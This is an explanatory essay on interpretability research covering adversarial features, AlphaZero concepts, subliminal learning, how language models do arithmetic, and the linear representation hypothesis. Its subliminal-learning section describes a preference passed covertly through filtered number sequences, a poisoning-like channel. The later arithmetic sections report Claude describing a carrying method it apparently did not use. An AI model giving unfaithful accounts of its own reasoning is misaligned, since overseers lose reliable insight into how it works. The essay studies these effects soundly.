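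These patterns also seem to be shared between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on altered pictures. The kinds that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. But some adversarial examples fool only one network, and other networks learn nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs".

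The patterns may be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Interference between features could also explain the patterns, even if each feature is ordinary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an alteration looks like noise because it pushes on many features at once, and these features share only their overlap with the target. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that interference is usually small in natural images, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur in them.

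Interference probably explains some adversarial examples, but it explains the relabelling experiment less well. The second classifier learned to recognise real cats from the alterations, so either the alterations contained real evidence about cats or the two networks packed their features in much the same way. Even if Ilyas and colleagues are right, only the evidence is unfamiliar, because the classifier still concludes that the picture shows a cat.

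### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers have a better chance of finding an unfamiliar concept in chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It still learned much of what people know about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people didn't already have.

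AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, $z_t^{+}$, with those along a line it rejected, $z_t^{-}$. They then looked for the sparsest vector $v$ that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step $t$:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t.$$

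If AlphaZero prefers the first line because it contains more of some feature, $v$ should point towards that feature. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

Many of the resulting vectors represented known concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept mattered. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the vectors.

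To test whether the concepts were novel, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the human ones did, no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%. Because the test relies on positions from human games, an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could pass it.

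Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each person had 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so together they solved 13 of 52 before studying the answers and 24 of 52 afterwards. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to its style, or from easier puzzles in the second set. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones.

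In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move leaves a weakness that later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Players already knew the bishop manoeuvre, but planning the queen sacrifice around it may have been new. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles beforehand and in two of four afterwards. Teaching a grandmaster another concept, playing for space while behind in material, didn't work. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

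Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's new concepts were related to familiar ones such as space and recapturing a piece. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats each concept as relevant, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. If so, AlphaZero found new combinations of ideas that chess players already have words for.

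### Human concepts that fade in later layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), a second chess study, reports a larger gap. The researchers trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, in an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The probes reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but by layer 15 most had fallen to 50–65% (50% is chance). The researchers conclude that the later layers "drift toward alien representations".

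A weak probe would give the same result. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations for the token that represents the chosen move, so they would miss a concept stored with other tokens. The third kind reads every token, yet usually does worse than the other two. It could match the simpler probe by ignoring all tokens except the one for the chosen move, so its low scores must be partly due to how well it was trained. Schut and colleagues also used themes from the same collection of test positions, and their vectors still separated positions correctly 90–92% of the time in AlphaZero's late layers. The two networks are very different, but the result shows that a strong chess network doesn't have to lose human concepts near its output.

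The transformer may also use a concept in its early layers and then discard it, since later layers may not need the concept once the move is chosen. Editing the activations would help distinguish these explanations. When Schut and colleagues strengthened human concepts in AlphaZero, it solved more puzzles about those concepts, with the largest gains for the concepts that the vectors captured best. If a similar edit to the transformer's early layers changed its moves, that would show that the concept matters to its play, even if probes can't find it in later layers.

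Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant with a shuffled starting position. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% when they applied probes trained on normal chess to the variant. This suggests that the network's representation of an outpost depends partly on familiar positions, but a representation can be narrower than a human concept without being a different concept. A low probe score means only that the probe didn't find the human concept, so it can't show that the network has a concept people have no words for.

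### A preference passed on in number sequences

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a preference through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any sign of owls, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect they called subliminal learning.

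Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect. In their strongest example, a Qwen student trained on ordinary number sequences named Donald Trump as its favourite politician about 0.06% of the time, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love him. But for some animals, students trained on numbers from a teacher told to love the animal named it less often, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect.

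The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would identify the teacher's about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%.

Cloud and colleagues thought the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. A simplified version of their argument shows why this would help. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has slightly different weights $\theta + \Delta$. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ measures how the outputs change with the weights. One small training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$, and

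$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{T}J\Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, even if the input is only a list of numbers.

Later evidence shows that starting from the same model as the teacher matters a great deal but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students that started from the same model as the teacher did so, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and training data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Students that learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of finished sequences showed no consistent advantage from starting from the same model.

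Part of the hidden signal can be simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping each number as frequent as before. In the Pythia models, this preserved 40–92% of the effect, so much of the signal was in these frequencies. In OLMo, another model family, it preserved only 5–36%.

The message also seems ordinary. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love cats shifts its activations mostly along one direction, and that the student learns a similar direction. When they removed this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Directions that couldn't make the original model prefer an animal, such as those for raccoons and frogs, didn't pass on a preference either.

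Researchers still disagree about when this happens. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they trained a small set of added weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found it noisy and very sensitive to the format of the prompts. But Tang and colleagues produced it in a small model by training all the weights. A fondness for cats is a familiar idea, though the code that carries it is strange. Blank and colleagues came closer to conveying something unfamiliar when they steered teachers along random directions, which have no evident meaning to people, and the students learned those directions too.

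### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose adding new words to a model's vocabulary. They keep the model's existing weights fixed and train only the list of numbers that represents the new word, using prompts that contain the word and pairs of better and worse replies. People can use a new word to teach the model something they want or to refer to something the model does.

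They mostly tested the first use. When they repeatedly asked Gemma, a small Google model, to guess a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses. Adding a new word for variety made its guesses much more diverse.

For the second use, they trained a word on the replies that Gemma rated best and worst. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings, so the new word's meaning reflected something about Gemma's standards that isn't apparent from the English word "good". The effect was modest, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

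In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could explain new words it had been taught. They taught Gemma words for seven properties, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. On average, using a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal replies and the examples it had learned from. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, had a stronger model summarise the answers, and put the summary in the prompt in place of the word. The summaries closed 83% of the gap, although Gemma had never been given a definition.

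Gemma's one-word synonyms were less reliable, and some were odd. It gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and cut those of Gemini, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but brevity is a human concept, and an English speaker might also guess that a lack answer leaves things out.

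They also taught Gemma a new word for replies that Gemini scores as more probable than a reference answer, a property that has no ordinary name. Gemma wrote such replies 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. This is better evidence that new words can be useful for concepts people don't have, but it doesn't show that any person learned the concept, only that Gemma did.

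### Whether a teachable concept can be alien

If grandmasters can learn AlphaZero's ideas from a few puzzles, perhaps people were always capable of understanding them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider a related objection, that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. They reply that people would struggle to communicate if they had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a good reason to coin a word, but it implies that people could already express the idea.

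A better reply is that being able to learn a concept is different from having it. Someone who hasn't yet learned AlphaZero's plan will misunderstand the move, even if a lesson would correct that. Similarly, some language models arrange numbers on circles, which are easy to understand from a diagram but hard to guess from the word "number". In either case, the nearest word can mislead a researcher labelling features today.

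The objection does limit what the chess study can show. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn, and chose grandmasters as the people most likely to understand those concepts. A search designed this way can't reveal whether AlphaZero also has concepts that nobody could learn.

Non-robust features are a harder case for the objection. Anyone can understand the phrase "a faint pattern that makes a cat more likely", but that doesn't help them find the pattern in a photograph. If having a concept includes being able to apply it, people don't have this one. Ilyas and colleagues call such features incomprehensible to humans, though they didn't try to train anyone to see them.

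Researchers could test this view by giving one group of people the nearest English label for a feature and another group many examples with feedback, then asking both to predict how strongly the feature responds to new inputs. If the second group did much better, the label was misleading but people could learn the concept. If neither group beat chance after long practice, while other networks learned the feature easily, the case that people cannot learn the concept would be much stronger.

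## Whether models do arithmetic the way people do, or the way they say they do

Arithmetic is a good place to look for differences between how models and people work, because anyone can check the answers and most people learned the same written method at school, which is to add the last digits, carry the one if needed, and move left.

### Adding numbers as angles

The clearest example is a very small, one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). In this arithmetic, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

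By then it was treating numbers as angles. For a whole number $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores each number $a$ as the pair $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, which is a point on a circle. Each time $a$ goes up by 1, the point moves round by the angle $w$, and after 113 steps it is back where it started. To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, but it has only their sines and cosines. School trigonometry supplies the missing step:

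$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

The attention and MLP layers compute these values. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn changes neither the sine nor the cosine.

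On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, almost a full turn. The network therefore uses five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. They wrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves and removed some of them. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five sines and five cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

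### The clock and the pizza

People add on a circle when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1, though nobody learns at school to add with cosines. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this example in *The Clock and the Pizza* and call the method the Clock. They also found that very similar networks can solve the same task in another way.

They trained networks on addition modulo 59. One with ordinary attention used the Clock. Another, whose attention couldn't vary with the input, also placed numbers on circles but then took the midpoint between the two points:

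$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{point}_a + \text{point}_b) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, a bit like saying which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza. It gives each answer $c$ the score

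$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The first factor makes the Pizza method detectable, because all the scores shrink when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. The Clock method's scores do not shrink in this way. For each of the second network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

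The network compensates for the blind spots by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. When the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength, the method they learned changed sharply from one to the other. Some networks used neither method and had no circles.

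A researcher therefore can't infer a network's method from the task, or even from finding that the network stores numbers on a circle. How different the methods are also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the variants are all versions of a single abstract algorithm.

A method can also look strange because researchers have analysed it with the wrong mathematics. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a frequency analysis designed for addition. Under an analysis designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies mattered, and the networks turned out to be converting multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo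 7. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, a network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

These networks learned only one kind of sum, whereas language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's MLP layers with 30 million learned features and drew an attribution graph of the features that led to the answer.

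The graph contains two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum roughly, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but does so exactly, combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the rough path only has to be right to within about 5.

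Both paths use what the researchers call lookup table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A model might need these because a feature that adds up evidence from each number, and switches on when the total passes a threshold, can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. If it switches on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also switch on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those two pairs contain the same first numbers and the same second numbers, and so the same total evidence. Such features can detect particular pairs, though, and a later feature can then switch on for any of the pairs that make 5.

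Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing some of the model's features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91, although 6 plus 6 ends in 2. The paths are clearly real, but the simple description of them doesn't predict every result.

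### What Claude said it had done

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method: it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They drew a graph for this longer conversation too and found the same features behind the 95, so the wording of the conversation hadn't led the model to use a different method.

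The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, where people usually describe carrying. Training produced whatever method of adding predicted sums well, so there is no obvious reason for the model's explanation to match its method.

This is one conversation with one model, and the graph could be missing a carrying step. But other researchers have looked for such a step directly. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a language model has a separate "carry the one" value that can be swapped between prompts. The test failed completely with random prompts. It had earlier seemed to find a carry value in the middle layers, but with prompts in which the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic*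 (2025) found largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and concluded that models probably handle carries somewhere else.

To add correctly, a model must account for the carry in some way. In Haiku, the rough path seems to do this by placing the sum in the nineties instead of the eighties, without the model having to produce a 1 and add it to the tens.

The model's mistakes wouldn't easily reveal which method it uses. Someone who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, but so does someone whose rough estimate comes out a little below 90. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies longer sums and infers that a model has lost a carry when a digit is one too low, or added an unnecessary one when the digit is one too high. That inference is reasonable if the model is known to carry, but it can't show that the model does. Sums without a carry would make a better test. There is no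 carry to forget in 32 + 51, but a bad enough estimate could still turn 83 into 73.

### The same feature in tables and citations

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active just before the end time of an observation. The observation had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45.

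The feature was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step without writing it out. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also help it reach 27 because the expression continues. In these cases the model is more like a person than its method for 36 + 59 might suggest, since someone who knows that 6 and 9 make 15 can use that fact in a timetable as easily as in a sum. The researchers don't know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the right numbers to add.

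### The limits of attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Researchers can't interpret a graph's error nodes, which stand for whatever the learned features miss. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so researchers can't use it to explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. When the model completed a sentence about the opposite of "small", one crucial step changed these attention patterns, and the graph couldn't show it.

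The readable diagrams also depend on how people group and name features. In arithmetic, the researchers could check a feature's name against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. When they had only examples from ordinary text, they thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 detected any sum ending in 5. Most topics don't allow such a complete check, so a similar mistake about a feature for refusing requests would be much harder to notice.

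A graph is therefore a hypothesis about how the model processes one prompt. The 36 + 59 graph deserves more trust than most because the intervention results were broadly consistent with it, but it doesn't show how often the model adds this way.

### Helixes and bags of rules

Other researchers have described addition in large models quite differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how three models store the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that nine quantities captured most of what mattered for addition:

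$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

The first quantity places the number on a line, and the others place it on four circles. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, attention heads bring the helixes for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

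To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activations for the right one. Inserting the model's own activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.3 at the best layer. Inserting a reconstruction from the helix alone raised it by 7.2, more than the 6.1 from a general-purpose summary that also used nine numbers. The helix did worse than the summary on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

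Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models combine the helixes by the Clock method, but they couldn't isolate the trigonometry it requires. They also accept that the models might use the Clock together with other methods.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from individual neurons and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that models answer with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each add a little support to some answers. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron supports every answer between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. The model gives the right answer, 158, because many rules support it.

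About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell more on sums that the rule covered than on others. The model's mistakes also look like the result of a vote, because the sums it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied than the sums it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

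The 91% depends on rule types that the researchers defined, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap to count as a match. Nikankin and colleagues warn that researchers often impose human abstractions on models, including in their own work. The helix has a similar problem, since one reason for including a circle with a period of 100 was that people count in tens.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B also uses addition for questions that aren't about numbers. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It stores the months in a circle (a later section discusses such shapes), but it doesn't find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

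The addition takes place in layer 18, largely in 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model solves several small problems in parallel, each on its own circle. On each circle, the model needs only the sum's remainder after dividing by the circle's size. The angles below show that the model adds by turning dials, just as the small network does.

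| Circle | August (8) | Six | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod 2 | 0, at 0° | 0, at 0° | 0, at 0° |
| Mod 5 | 3, at 216° | 1, at 72° | 4, at 288° |
| Mod 10 | 8, at 288° | 6, at 216° | 4, at 504° − 360° = 144° |

These three results fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24. The model also has larger circles of 20, 50 and 100, and the circle of 20 puts 14 directly opposite 4 and 24. A position on the circle of 100 identifies any number up to 100, but the small circles make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. Neighbours are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 and on opposite sides of the circle of 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons that deal with odd and even numbers, the model gave more probability to the numbers just above and below the right answer.

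The neurons in this model can multiply two readings of the residual stream, which the trigonometric formulas require. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading mainly from the starting point and the other mainly from the number to be added.

The best evidence that the model computes 14 before converting it to February comes from swapping activations between prompts. Researchers took the part of the activations that carries the answer to "six months after August" and put it into an ordinary sum. Swaps like this made the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Activations from two month questions with the same answer could also produce different numbers, such as 3 and 15 for March. Putting activations from 6 + 8 into a month question made the model answer February, and such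 swaps worked about as often as the model normally gets months right.

This also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. It often got "twenty months after October" wrong, but the swap showed that it had usually reached the correct sum, 30, and then failed to turn it into a month. Switching off the 28 neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%.

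They then tried to change the answer by moving the activations round the circles. For "four months after March", setting the circles to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. These edits worked only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Feucht and colleagues say this may mean that the circles alone can't fully override the rest of the model, and Goodfire calls the causal story "compelling, but incomplete". An edit that large could also have effects that don't occur when the model runs normally. The swaps between prompts didn't enlarge anything, so the evidence they give that the model computes a sum is stronger than the evidence from steering that these circles fully represent it.

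The study covers one model and only questions about moving forwards in time. It also doesn't explain how the model gets from 14 to February. Oddly, the model couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, even though it correctly answered 82% of questions about moving up to a year ahead.

### Whether these accounts conflict

The helix and the bag of rules largely describe the same process at different levels. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the two accounts don't simply reflect different models. If a neuron reads the circle of 10 and fires only in one part of it, a chart of the sums that activate it will look like a rule for sums ending in, say, 4. The chart for a neuron that reads the line or a large circle will look like a rule for a range of answers. Claude's two paths also resemble readings of a large circle and a small one.

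A handful of circles can't describe all of Haiku's number features, because some are for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95. Nikankin and colleagues think circles are only part of a more complex mechanism.

They also disagree about whether the model has a general procedure. The written method that children learn for two-digit numbers works for numbers of any length, but there is no reason to expect that of a collection of rules about particular ranges. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined this in Llama 3.2 1B. After ordinary training on arithmetic, the last digits of the two numbers could be read from the model's activations, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Even when the model represented these digits better, its accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. This is evidence that this small model lacks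 a general procedure, although it may also have had trouble representing the longer numbers.

The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B lie between these two extremes. They do the same job for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, which is more general than a rule about one range of numbers. But the tests covered only small numbers, and reuse across topics doesn't show that the neurons would work for larger ones.

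### How people add in their heads

Carrying is a method for written arithmetic, so it is a poor standard for judging what a model does without writing anything down. Many people would add 36 and 59 in their heads by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. Lindsey and colleagues note that many people have also memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as Claude has. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's direct answers to mental arithmetic, in which the result of a simple sum can come to mind without conscious steps.

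The circles have a familiar counterpart in decimal digits, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe as a kind of helix with circles of 10, 100 and so on, since the last digit returns to 0 after every ten numbers. They suspect that models use circles because a position on a long line is hard to read accurately, which is also why people use digits instead of slide rules.

Models still differ from people in how they add. Someone who rounds 59 to 60 knows exactly how much to subtract afterwards, whereas Claude's rough path gives only an estimate and needs the last digit to correct it. The models in these studies also read a number such as 36 as a single token, so they have no separate 3 and 6 to put in columns. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might add differently.

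People can also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. Nisbett and Wilson doubted human introspection, and an adult who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 might well describe a calculation if asked how they knew. Claude's case is surprising mostly because it described in detail a procedure that the researchers found no sign of.

### What a model's account of its method is worth

Models' explanations do carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model read other models' explanations of their answers and predict what those models would do in related cases. The explanations improved its predictions for every model tested. For the models whose explanations helped most, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. But some explanations were seriously misleading. In a dilemma about pedestrians, one model's explanation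 implied that it wouldn't swerve, but it did when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

A model's explanation can predict its answers without correctly describing how it reached them. Claude's account of carrying predicts its answers to two-digit sums very well, because carrying gives the right answer and Claude usually does too. The account would pass a test of prediction and still be wrong about the method. A model's explanations can therefore give an auditor some help in predicting what it will do with similar questions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it is using a method that will fail somewhere else.

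*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after it has answered. If the explanation leaves out something that affected the answer, the model may not have used that information when explaining, or it may have used it without mentioning it. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so asking more questions may not show which happened. Researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the explanation changes.

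*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training could make such explanations accurate, and whether a model can learn to describe its own workings better than another model can describe them. The experiments with injected thoughts give some reason for hope, since models sometimes reported the concepts researchers had put into their activations. But naming a concept that is present is easier than describing how several features combined to produce a number.

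The steps a model writes before its answer can be better evidence of its method than an explanation it gives afterward, because the model can use those steps as it continues. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that changes the carry in a written four-digit sum and keeps the rest of the arithmetic fixed. If the next digit changed to match, the written carry would be part of the model's method. Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered 95, so that description can't have helped it reach the answer.

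## Whether a concept is a single direction

A model that stores 36 as a position on several circles isn't storing it as one direction. Yet probes, steering and sparse autoencoders mostly assume that each concept has a direction of its own. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

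$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activation on the text $x$. Each $w_j$ is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, such as "written in French", and $\rho_j(x)$ is how strongly that concept is present. Under the hypothesis, a concept is a direction, its strength is the length along that direction, and concepts combine by addition.

The idea that a concept is a single direction is appealing partly because it lets researchers describe an activation as a list of concepts, each with its own strength. Early evidence came from word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

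The way transformers are built also gives reason to expect concepts to be directions. Most of their operations multiply activations by matrices, which can easily read a direction. They also repeatedly rescale activations, which makes overall length an unreliable place to keep information. Much of what works in interpretability depends on the hypothesis being roughly true. Researchers have found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and adding one of these to the activations usually changes the model's behaviour as expected.

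The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom", and describes giving up on the question of whether it was true in order to work out what it meant. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The weak version is hard to refute because another example can always support it. There are now several counterexamples to the strong version, and one would be enough to refute it.

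### Days and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder entries that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's activations, and the months did the same in another's.

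Any two directions span a plane, so they needed a way to tell a genuinely two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that are statistically independent,

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b),$$

or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and breeds of dog are an example of the second. A circle fails both tests, because knowing how far along one axis a point lies narrows down where it is on the other, and most points use both axes. In practice the researchers had to measure degrees of reducibility. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28.

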